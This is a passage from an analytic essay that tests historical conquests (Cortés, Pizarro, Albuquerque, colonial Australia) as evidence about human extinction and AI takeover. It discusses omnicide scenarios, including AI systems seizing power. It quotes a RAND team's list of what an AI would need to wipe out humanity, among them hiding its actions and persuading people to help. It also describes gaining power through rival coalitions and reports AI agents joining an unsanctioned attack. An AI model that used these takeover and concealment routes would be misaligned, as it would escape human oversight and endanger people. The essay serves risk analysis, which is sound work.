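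An objector could reply that contempt still mattered, because settlers who valued Aboriginal lives might have stopped when they saw people starving. This is reasonable, especially since conquest made the epidemics deadlier, but it changes premise 1. The settlers' fault would then be that they didn't care enough about the consequences, and someone can have that fault without ever doubting that the victims are human.

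It is also much easier to imagine someone being careless about humanity as a whole than hating it. CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, quotes Luke Kemp's view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". Someone with that kind of power can risk everyone's future without regarding anyone as non-human.

These unintended deaths are still only weak evidence about extinction, because nearly all the peoples described earlier had survivors, even after the worst epidemics. But the deaths show that a people can lose most of its members without anyone wanting it, so dehumanisation is not the only danger.

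### Being human was no protection

Being human did not save the Taíno or the Herero, because their safety depended on whether armed colonisers cared that they were human. So we can't rely on our own humanity to keep us safe, since it protects us only from those who recognise it and think it matters.

Some killers seem not to have needed to dehumanise their victims. Moses describes how the British recruited Aboriginal men into native police units and sent them to kill other Aboriginal people. In 1788 Australia had between 300 and 500 peoples, with as many languages, and the British chose recruits from places far apart. The troopers had to speak English to one another and felt no bond with the people they were ordered to massacre. They saw the victims as foreigners, but need not have thought of them as less than human.

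The objector can accept all this and point out that people who exclude others from humanity still regard themselves as human, as every conqueror discussed so far did. But premise 2 is about what any one person thinks of everybody, and everyone could be in danger even if no single person thinks badly of everybody.

If the world consisted of two alliances that each regarded the other as vermin, nobody would regard all of humanity as non-human, so premise 2 would be true. But if each alliance had a weapon that would wipe out the other, and both used it, everyone would die. Premise 2 would guarantee survivors only if one side were sure to survive the war. In past conquests one side did survive, because neither had weapons that could destroy both.

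### Killing everyone without wanting to

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide possible omnicides into those where no one intended to kill and those where a state, another institution, individuals or an AI did. They put each event in the first class that fits, and give an invented scenario for each class. Their use of "omnicide" is a little looser than the definition given earlier, because it includes events that kill almost everyone. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician in Toronto.

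| Who intends to kill | Scenario | Does anyone set out to kill every human? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber human voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. | No |
| States | Governments program drone fleets to strike back automatically. Each counterattack triggers another until the war is global. | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with its government releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. | No |
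| Individuals | Groups rehearse the murder of all humans in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | Yes |
| An AI | AI systems take power, keep the survivors entertained, and later harvest them for raw materials. | Only the AI |

Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" more broadly than usual. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which treats a murderer whose act also kills bystanders as having murdered them too. If a government sets out to kill its enemies and nearly everyone dies, they count that as an intentional omnicide, even though nobody wanted that outcome. Human beings set out to kill everyone in only one of the five scenarios, so premise 2 would rule out only that one, even if it were true without exception.

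These stories were written to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They come with no probabilities, and each requires many things to go wrong in sequence. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, doubts that anything like them could happen unintentionally. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how his team looked for ways an AI could kill every human, starting from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat.

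The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable. According to Vermeer, "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident."

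This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks intentions don't matter. If Vermeer is right, small groups would survive almost any disaster unless something deliberately killed them. Past conquests fit his view, since survivors often lived where the conquerors couldn't or didn't bother to reach them.

However, his team studied how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. Critch and Tsimerman's first scenario is much slower, with people losing their farmland over several years to an economy that no longer needs them. Ruling out accidents also doesn't rule out indifference. An AI could manufacture those greenhouse gases for some industrial purpose, knowing what they would do but without wishing to kill anyone, which would be neither an accident nor an attempt at omnicide. Nobody knows how likely that is.

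### An agent that is not human

Premise 2 is plausible because the people who might destroy humanity are themselves human. An AI system with its own goals would not be, so it could treat every human being as an outsider without being mistaken about who is human.

Suppose conquered peoples died because a stronger party did not regard them as its own kind. An AI far more powerful than we are could regard all of us that way, so the more firmly someone who raises this objection believes premise 1, the more worrying they should find the comparison.

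The comparison has limits because premise 1 is about human beings, who wanted land and were capable of contempt, and AI systems might differ in both respects. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, suggests that even a slight concern for human welfare could be enough for AI to leave people alive and comfortable, because doing so would take few resources. The essay still predicts that humanity would lose power for good, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

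Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

He thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that killing a population is easy once you control it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would have billions of years to do it.

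Genocides show that killers who control a population don't need advanced weapons, but control doesn't always lead to extermination. The captors of the Moriori controlled them for nearly 30 years, and about 100 Moriori were still alive at the end. The captors had wanted workers, so they had a reason to keep some Moriori alive. An AI that could run its own factories and power stations would not need human workers, so it would need some other reason to spare us.

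The LessWrong essay is right that people have a kind of influence over AI that conquered peoples never had over their conquerors, since developers can retrain a model or decide not to release it. But many developers make these decisions separately. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that if AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible, competition and failures of coordination mean that someone will build it. He adds that making such AI share human aims appears to be a hard technical problem. The LessWrong essay describes a similar problem, in which each company or government has good reasons to automate, and together they lose control.

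Colonial Australia also shows that creating something doesn't guarantee control over it. The British government created the colony, appointed its governors and asked them to treat Aboriginal people kindly. But settlers moved inland faster than the authorities could follow, and when troops arrived they sided with the settlers. The ability to give instructions is therefore reassuring only if somebody can enforce them. This example doesn't show how hard AI will be to steer, because software is very different from settlers.

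### People who want everyone dead

A narrower version of the objection holds. Conquerors wanted to live on the land or profit from it, so the record of conquest is weak evidence that people would deliberately kill everyone, including themselves.

The history of conquest is very weak evidence about how many people would choose human extinction. Suppose that a button would kill every human being. Perhaps one person in a million would press it, or perhaps one in a billion, which would be 8,000 or 8 of the 8 billion people alive. The history of conquest would look the same in either case, since the settlers of Tasmania wanted pasture and Cortés wanted an empire, so the likelihood ratio between the two estimates is about one.

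The number could still matter a great deal. If each of these people independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting hold of such a button, the chance that at least one of them did would be:

- with 8 people: 1 − 0.9999^8 ≈ 0.08 per cent
- with 8,000 people: 1 − 0.9999^8000 ≈ 55 per cent

These figures are invented, but they show why the few people who have wanted omnicide are worth studying. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think at least a handful of such people almost certainly exist among 8 billion. They cite the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group whose manifesto called humankind an "alien species" and a "virus". If its members meant it, premise 2 is literally false, because they regarded all of humanity much as some conquerors regarded their victims.

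Most groups that sound omnicidal plan to survive. The members of RISE, another radical environmental group, wanted to kill everyone else and repopulate the planet themselves, and Aum Shinrikyo also planned to spare its own members. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims that people often confuse: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war, and causing human extinction. Many dangerous people want only one of these. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down civilisation but would have been content for people to live as they did in the Stone Age.

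One recent attacker did want an end to all life. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He injured four people and was the only one to die, according to Lawfare. The clinic stored its embryos elsewhere, so none were harmed. A manifesto attributed to him supports efilism ("life" spelled backwards), the view that life involves so much suffering that it should end, and expresses the hope of "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life" (The Intercept, 2025).

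Recognising other people as human does not always make someone want them to live. The manifesto's reasoning was based on an objection to the suffering of all sentient beings, which presupposes that people have minds and that their pain matters. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) recalls a 1958 paper by R. N. Smart about negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is ultimately about minimising suffering. Smart pointed out, as a problem for the view, that it seems to call for a "world-exploder", since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. Critch and Tsimerman mention another motive, a wish to punish humanity for evils that include past genocides.

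Torres thinks many more people wish for the end of our species than these cases suggest. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* argues that several ideologies popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism and longtermism, would eliminate *Homo sapiens* just as surely as efilism would. Torres admits that many of their supporters would vehemently reject this description. Hoping that humans will one day have very different successors is also very different from wanting to kill anyone, and if those successors were our descendants, their replacing us wouldn't be extinction as defined here. People with such hopes shouldn't count among those who would press the button.

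Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance that terrorists will destroy humanity to be extremely low, at least for now. One person acting alone would find it very hard to kill everyone, and a group would be hard to recruit because few ideologies could persuade all its members to want that. But their estimate depends on how hard the killing is, and biotechnology is making some of it easier. Researchers at the University of Alberta, for example, have synthesised horsepox, a virus that is harmless to people but belongs to the same family as smallpox. If a single person could ever make and spread a sufficiently deadly pathogen, the difficulty of recruiting a group would no longer reduce the risk.

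### Four threats

How much the objection matters depends on which danger we are trying to estimate.

| Threat | What the objection does to the evidence from past conquests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate omnicide by people | Weakens it | Conquerors meant to survive, and very few people want everyone dead. |
| War between groups | Leaves it unchanged | Each side only has to be willing to destroy the other. Whether anyone survives depends on the weapons. |
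| An engineered pandemic | Leaves it unchanged | A pathogen can spread far beyond the people its makers wanted to kill, or escape by accident. |
| Misaligned AI | Strengthens it | An AI could treat all humans as outsiders, which is the position the objector thinks was fatal to conquered peoples. |

Evidence marked "unchanged" can still be weak. Past wars are a poor guide to a war that kills everyone, and no past epidemic came from a pathogen that a laboratory had designed to be as deadly as possible. A pathogen released in order to kill all of humanity would belong in the first row.

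The entry for AI depends on premise 1. If dehumanisation was the main reason for the conquests, it isn't grounds for dismissing the comparison with AI, because AI is the case in which all of us could be outsiders. If the conquerors mainly wanted land and labour, dehumanisation gives no extra reason to worry about AI, but the objection doesn't apply either. The relevant questions are then whether an AI would want something that people have, and whether it would still need people after taking it.

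## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show about takeover by a small force?

Some people find it hard to imagine how an AI could take what it wanted from humanity. It would start out in a laboratory with little money and no army, so it seems that it could overpower humanity only if it were stronger than everyone else combined, which would require almost magical technology.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean each won enormous power with very few men in the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, said he was no historian, and he had read little more than Wikipedia at the time, so his account needs checking.

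### Three campaigns

Cortés reached the coast of central Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannons and 13 horses (Kokotajlo's figure) or 16 (according to Bernal Díaz, one of the soldiers). The governor of Cuba had tried to stop him from sailing. He put his ships out of action so that his men couldn't go home, then marched on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo puts the city's population at more than 200,000, though some historians think it was nearer 60,000.

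The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city that November. By Cortés's own account, he soon took Moctezuma hostage and governed through him. The next spring a second Spanish force, about twice the size of Cortés's, landed with orders to arrest him. He left some of his men in the capital, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Kokotajlo doesn't mention the massacre. Moctezuma died during the revolt, killed by his own people according to Spanish sources and by the Spaniards according to Aztec ones. The Spaniards fled by night in the summer of 1520 and lost hundreds of men. They came back with a far larger army and besieged the city from May 1521 until it fell in August.

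Cortés never faced the Aztecs with only 500 men. Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs, joined him in September 1519, after fighting him first, and Tlaxcalan warriors were with him when he first entered the capital, Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo's most important error is placing this alliance after Cortés's flight from the city.

Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had swept through it a few years earlier, and the emperor Atahualpa had just beaten his brother in a civil war. Pizarro met him at Cajamarca, ambushed him and took him prisoner. Pizarro's men, many of them on horseback, did most of the killing with swords. They had only about a dozen handguns and a few small cannons, though Kokotajlo says that a volley of gunfire killed Atahualpa's attendants. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom, executed Atahualpa the following year and took the capital,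 Cuzco, with the help of Andean peoples who resented Inca rule. Manco, whom they had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

Portugal planned to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the harbours and straits along its routes, so Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires. With about 1,000 European soldiers at a time, he took Goa in 1510, lost it within months, retook it and then captured Malacca in 1511. Some of his opponents had more cannons. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, but that year Afonso failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea. He had also failed at Calicut in 1510, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

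| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans at the start | About 500 | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Target | Aztec empire (several million people) | Inca empire (larger still) | Trading ports from Arabia to Malaya |
| Local divisions | Aztecs against Tlaxcala and discontented subjects | Civil war, discontented subjects | Rival ports and rulers |
| New epidemic | Smallpox, halfway through the war | Probably smallpox, before he arrived | None |
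| Main technical advantage | Steel and horses | Steel and horses | Ships and their guns |
| Outcome | Capital fell in 1521 | Capital fell in 1533, last stronghold in 1572 | Took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but not Aden |

### Four lessons

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, despite four handicaps.

The first is having very few resources. He says that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. The gap was enormous, but this exaggerates it even by his own figures. He puts the Aztec force in the final siege at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, which is 160 to 600 times as many as Cortés landed with.

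The second is having only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Spanish soldiers wore armour, but the Aztecs could still kill them, and gunpowder was scarce. An AI might therefore need only better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion, not swarms of tiny self-copying robots. Kokotajlo also suggests that the conflict might be between two groups of people rather than between humans and robots. A group with AI advisers could defeat the other, and the advisers could end up in charge.

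The conquerors also knew little about the places they invaded. When Cortés sailed, Spaniards had known of the Americas for less than thirty years. He had heard only rumours of a rich empire and learned the rest on the way. If an AI knew little about the world outside its training but learned fast, its initial ignorance might not protect us for long.

Kokotajlo finds the fourth handicap, disunity, the most surprising. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, Pizarro's followers fought a civil war in Peru, and Afonso took Malacca against a rival's orders. AI systems might likewise defeat humanity even while competing fiercely with one another. But competition could also help us, because an AI racing against other AIs might attack before it was strong enough to win. Cortés had reason to hurry, since another Spaniard might have reached the Aztecs first, and his haste nearly got him killed.

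### Was it the smallpox?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied that Kokotajlo's essay had left out the main cause, Old World diseases. In his view, these diseases destroyed the Aztecs and Incas, and technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He pointed to Africa, where people had more resistance to those diseases. Europeans didn't conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to treat malaria. If Barnett is right, the lesson for AI is mainly about engineered pandemics.

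Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that the epidemics didn't change the odds enough to matter. If a region had 10,000 times as many people as the force invading it, and disease killed 90 per cent of them, the survivors would still outnumber the invaders by 1,000 to 1. Barnett replied that a society which has lost 90 per cent of its people is far weaker than its remaining population would imply, because nobody is left to give orders or carry them out.

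Both used too high a figure, since the 90 per cent loss took about a century and the smallpox of 1520 killed at most half of Mexico's people. Losing half the population would reduce odds of 10,000 to 1 only to 5,000 to 1, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But Barnett's point about leadership doesn't depend on the total death toll. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the war between Atahualpa and his brother.

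The timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo's argument less than he thought. As he noted, Cortés had entered the capital, seized its ruler and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. But by then the Aztecs had also driven Cortés out, so the part of the campaign he fought without the help of disease ended in defeat.

Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as a test, since it killed about as large a share of Europeans. He predicted that no small group of outsiders had taken over a large region in the turmoil, and he was broadly right. The nearest exception may be the Ottomans, who fought as allies of one side in a Byzantine civil war and seized their first permanent foothold in Europe in 1354, seven years after plague reached Constantinople. They took almost another century to capture the city. So an epidemic alone doesn't enable a small outside force to take over a country,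 though it may help one that already has allies there.

After the first criticisms, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct. One of the books was *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, which appears to be a combined edition of William Prescott's histories from the 1840s.

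In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books, the historian Jason Dyck traces the popular picture of a few brave and resourceful Europeans defeating vast empires largely to Prescott. He calls the question of how a small group of Spaniards managed this "misleading". Reading Prescott was a poor way to check a story that Prescott himself did much to spread. This doesn't show that Kokotajlo is wrong about disease, but his withdrawal of the caveat shouldn't carry much weight.

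### Whose war was it?

Dyck objects to the question because most of the people who fought on the Spanish side weren't Spanish. Restall (2023) makes the same point in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003. Black and Indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and many Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

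By Kokotajlo's own count, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs at the siege of Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards were about 1 per cent of their own army. At the extremes of these ranges, Cortés either had the larger army or was outnumbered by nearly four to one. Such odds are within the normal range for a war, so the siege doesn't show that 1,000 men can defeat 300,000.

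The Spaniards' local allies had their own aims. According to Dyck, the historian Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found the newcomers useful. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often proposed the alliance. According to HistoryNet's review of a later book of his, he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who managed to survive other people's civil war.

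This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Cortés won through superior cunning, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because the Spaniards still ended up in charge. Later in 2020, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A would-be ruler persuades people to obey, partly by winning battles and partly by becoming the leader whom everyone expects everyone else to follow. Each victory brings in allies for the next one. On this account, the conquests show that a small group can gain control of a large coalition, which then does most of the fighting.

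The Tlaxcalans made a reasonable choice in joining Cortés. The Aztecs had been their enemies for generations, and Spain later treated Tlaxcala better than other conquered peoples. But they could hardly have known how many more Spaniards would come. Kokotajlo says the conquests needed little support from home. That is true of support from the Crown, but ships kept bringing Cortés men, horses and gunpowder after his defeat in 1520. Even if Moctezuma had killed every Spaniard in his capital, he might still have faced another expedition later.

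An AI could gain power in a similar way if rival companies or governments each relied on it to get ahead of the others. It could do this without fooling them about everything, as long as they feared one another more than they feared it.

### Steel, ships and experience

Historians disagree about how large a technical advantage the Spanish had. Restall plays down guns, which were scarce, slow to load and useless when the powder got damp (passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). He thinks the steel sword was the most important weapon, because it outreached Indigenous weapons and let a Spaniard fight for hours with only light wounds. In his view, disease, Indigenous disunity and steel explain most of the outcome, and an expedition that lacked any one of them would very probably have failed. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics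 of social climbing cowboys*) accepts the point about swords but finds Restall less convincing when he disputes the superiority of Spanish weapons in general.

The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part IV* (2021) that the conquerors' advantage was overwhelming. He thinks any one of germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would have given almost any Old World farming society a decisive advantage. Most of these were ancient, so a Roman legion would have had many of the same strengths if it could have crossed the Atlantic.

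Restall and Devereaux could both be right, because they are answering different questions. Restall is explaining how expeditions of a few hundred men survived, and he says that every factor was necessary. Devereaux argues that almost any of the factors was sufficient, but his question is whether some Old World society would eventually have conquered the Americas. For example, Cortés might easily have died in 1520, and Mexico might still have fallen to someone else.

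If Devereaux is right, Kokotajlo's second lesson needs changing, at least for the Americas. A technical lead of thousands of years isn't modest, even if the better weapon is only a sword. Kokotajlo's best evidence against such a large gap is that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Afonso is the better example of a modest lead. His enemies on land also had steel, horses and gunpowder, though according to ACOUP, local ships couldn't match Portuguese warships. But Sharman (2019) argues in *Empires of the weak* that the Portuguese and later Europeans dominated the sea mostly by default, because the major Asian states cared much more about land. Afonso's success may therefore show that a small force can take something its stronger neighbours don't value much. Most governments would care more about losing their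 power grids or data centres.

Kokotajlo's other explanation is that the Spaniards knew better how to deal with strangers because they had done it before. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have taken over Mexico. This explanation is plausible for Pizarro, who seems to have copied Cortés when he took Atahualpa hostage, but other men had the same experience and failed.

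### Expeditions that failed

In his first essay, Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking his cases, arguing that the conquistadors didn't have many failures. When asked about this at his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. According to Restall, failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include Francisco de Montejo's early attempts on Yucatán, the first campaigns in the mountains of northern Oaxaca and an expedition from Peru into the Amazon.

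Several of the failures had experienced leaders. Pedro de Alvarado, who had been one of Cortés's captains in Mexico, took an army from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the Indigenous people he had forced to go with him died in the snow of the Andes, and by the time he got through, another Spaniard had already claimed the region. Dyck says that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this expedition only in passing, which helps explain why the failures are easy to miss.

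Hernando de Soto's expedition is an even better test, because he had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca. According to History News Network, he spent his Peruvian fortune on the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the Americas, and took it to La Florida, where others had already failed. He landed in 1539 with about 600 men and repeatedly took local chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had done with Atahualpa. He got food and porters this way, but he did not win an empire. He died three years later, and roughly half his men eventually reached Mexico.

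Seizing the ruler worked best where one ruler commanded millions of people. The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler to seize, and Spain needed about 20 years to conquer the north of the peninsula. The last independent Maya kingdom, further south, fell only in 1697. A society may be easier to take over if it depends on a few people or systems.

The failures don't refute Kokotajlo's main claim, which is only that such conquests are possible, but they do mean that we can't use his three cases to estimate how probable one is. The failures also shouldn't reassure us much, because defenders who usually win can still lose if attackers keep coming. If each expedition had a 1 in 10 chance of conquering an empire and 20 set out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

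They may also learn between attacks, which this calculation ignores. Inca forces captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder for them.

Whole regions also held out. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, western Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas from about 1500 to 1800, and mostly held small coastal settlements in Africa and Asia. This fits Barnett's emphasis on disease, but it fits Devereaux's emphasis on weapons equally well, since people in the Americas had neither steel nor horses.

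Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution by local support and, above all, by deference to powerful non-Western states. In 1690 the English East India Company had to beg the Mughal emperor's pardon after losing a war against him, but by 1765 it was collecting Bengal's taxes. A weak newcomer's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. A company that hoped to rule India and one that only wanted to trade there would both have apologised in 1690, so the apology is almost no evidence of which kind the Company was (the likelihood ratio is close to one).

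### Warnings and muskets

The Aztecs also came up in a dispute about whether to believe warnings of disaster. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compared fears about superintelligent AI to religious prophecy. People have often claimed that a god-like being would soon arrive and bring paradise or ruin, and they have nearly always been wrong.

A reader called Jackson replied in the comments on *The AI messiah* that the reference class was too narrow. He imagined an Aztec ruler in 1519 who hears that strangers have landed in giant boats. Some priests suggest that a god is returning. The priests' prophecies have always failed before, so the ruler ignores the report, and the strangers destroy his civilisation. Jackson added that sudden European invasions might outnumber predictions of religious apocalypse, because so many peoples had suffered them.

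Briggs welcomed the reply but still classed warnings about AI with messianic claims. He said he had wanted to point out how they sound to outsiders, and hadn't meant to talk anyone out of worrying about AI.

Jackson compares invasions that happened with prophecies that people made. To judge the track record of warnings, we would also have to count the strangers who landed without conquering anyone. Spanish ships visited the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518 and sailed away, so a scout who predicted disaster in either year would have seemed wrong. The real Moctezuma did act on the reports he received in 1519. He sent envoys with gifts and followed the Spaniards' progress closely, but had no response that worked.

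Another reader asked whether knowing about the Europeans had ever helped anyone. Jackson gave the example of the Musket Wars, up to 3,000 battles and raids among Māori between 1807 and 1837. The tribes that got muskets first expanded at the expense of their neighbours, though he thought the wars did Māori as a whole far more harm than good. From 1818, Hongi Hika, a chief of the northern Ngāpuhi, used muskets to raid tribes who still fought with wood and stone. He made his captives work on flax, which he traded for more muskets.

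The Musket Wars resemble Kokotajlo's thought experiment about local warriors with foreign weapons. Ngāpuhi won battle after battle but never took over the country, partly because their rivals soon bought muskets too. By contrast, nobody would sell the Aztecs horses and swords. How long a small lead lasts may matter more than its size, and depends on whether rivals can copy or buy the new technology.

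The wars also harmed the Moriori, who had taken no part in the arms race. The tribes that invaded them in 1835 had fought in the wars and brought their guns.

### What the conquerors wanted from the conquered

All three conquerors needed living people. The Spaniards at first left many local rulers in place and took over the systems of tribute and compulsory labour that the Aztecs and Incas had built. Dyck describes capturing slaves as a major motive for the early expeditions, and adds that friars used forced labour to build their monasteries. The Portuguese wanted merchants to keep trading and to pay them for permission to do so.

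So these cases are evidence about losing control rather than about extinction. For an AI to cause extinction by this route, two things have to happen:

chance of extinction = chance that AI takes control × chance that everyone then dies

Suppose someone puts the chance that an AI gains power at 5 per cent, and the chance that it then causes human extinction at 20 per cent, so that the overall risk is 1 per cent. If reading about Cortés persuades them to double the first figure, the risk rises to 2 per cent. The second figure should stay the same, because how easily Cortés gained power is not evidence of what an AI would do with it.

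The survival of so many Mexicans and Peruvians is a weak reason to lower the second figure. They survived partly because Spain needed workers, and an AI might not need any. Afonso's retaking of Goa shows how much the need for workers can matter. By his own account, he had about 6,000 Muslims killed, including women and children, but spared the Hindu farmers. He regarded the Muslims as enemies and needed somebody to work the land.

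The Spaniards also met people they had little use for. In northern Mexico, they used the name Chichimeca for various nomadic peoples, who had no tribute system to take over and who attacked the road to the silver mines. From the 1550s, Spain fought what officials called a war of fire and blood against them, and sold captives into slavery. After about 40 years, it gave up and bought peace with food, clothing and land. The Chichimeca survived because they could still fight, which made continuing the war cost Spain more than feeding them.

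People who had already lost control to an AI might have neither protection. At first the AI would probably need them to run power stations, make computer chips and win over other people, and the alliances of Cortés and Pizarro are most relevant to that period. If it later learned to do without them, they would have no labour to withhold and perhaps no means of resistance. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests had no equivalent stage, because the conquerors always needed somebody to grow their food.

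### Does an AI want anything?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared a contest between AI and humanity to guns against sticks. In 2026 a critic objected that colonisers invaded because they were competing for land and resources, whereas AI has no hunger, has no goals except those that people give it, and produces nothing without a prompt. The critic preferred to compare AI to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which nobody meant to create and which have no plans to attack us. The critic accepted that the danger is real but attributed it to human carelessness.

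We can't assume an AI would share the conquistadors' motives, but it could have a reason to seek resources without feeling hunger. Cortés wanted gold for what it would buy. Similarly, an AI with almost any large task could do more of it with more money and computing power, even if a person had set the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an unsanctioned attack on another company, Hugging Face. This is good evidence that AI systems can act together in harmful ways that their developers never asked for, so the fact that they need a prompt to start offers little protection. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. The attack is not evidence that they wanted power or territory, or that they could have kept control of anything they seized.

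## How should a historical analogy be tested before it changes an estimate?

Cortés began with a few hundred men, and a dangerous AI might begin on a few computers. But Cortés also needed people to grow his food, and an AI would not. The comparison can sound convincing or silly depending on which of these facts comes up first. To guard against this, we can go through the same five steps every time:

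1. State the claim that the past case might support.
2. List how the past case and the new one are alike and how they differ.
3. Work out which of those features caused the outcome.
4. Search for similar cases that ended differently.
5. Decide how far to change the estimate.

These steps still require judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable rule for valid reasoning by analogy. But the steps help two people find out where they disagree.

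### Stating the claim

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a type of influenza that doctors linked to the pandemic of 1918. Officials feared a repeat, and by December the US government had vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic followed, and the government stopped the programme when some people developed a paralysing illness after vaccination.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, discuss this case in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They recommend writing down what you know, what is unclear and what you are presuming before you compare a situation with the past. In 1976, officials knew that the virus had spread among soldiers at one camp. It was unclear whether it would spread further, and anyone who had 1918 in mind was presuming that it might be just as deadly.

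At a meeting that March, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to store the vaccine rather than give it to everyone. He got no clear answer. Some of the scientists involved estimated the probability of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. Neustadt and May think we should ask of any presumption what evidence would change our minds about it.

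The officials may still have been right to prepare, since even a 1 in 10 chance of another 1918 would have justified a great deal of preparation. But they had never stated the claim in a way that new evidence could count against.

"AI would be like the conquistadors" has the same fault. It could mean any of these:

- A small force can take over a much larger society.
- A much stronger party usually destroys a weaker one when their aims conflict.
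- A powerful AI would kill everyone.

The conquest of Mexico is good evidence that a small force can take over a large society, at least if it finds local allies. It is much weaker evidence about what usually happens, and hardly any evidence that an AI would kill everyone.

### Likenesses and differences

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse compared two cases by listing their features in columns. The shared features are the *positive analogy*, and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* is the features of the familiar case that the new one may or may not have.

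| | Spanish conquest of Mexico | A powerful AI in conflict with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Rival peoples each hoped to gain from the newcomers. | Rival companies and governments each hope to gain from AI. |
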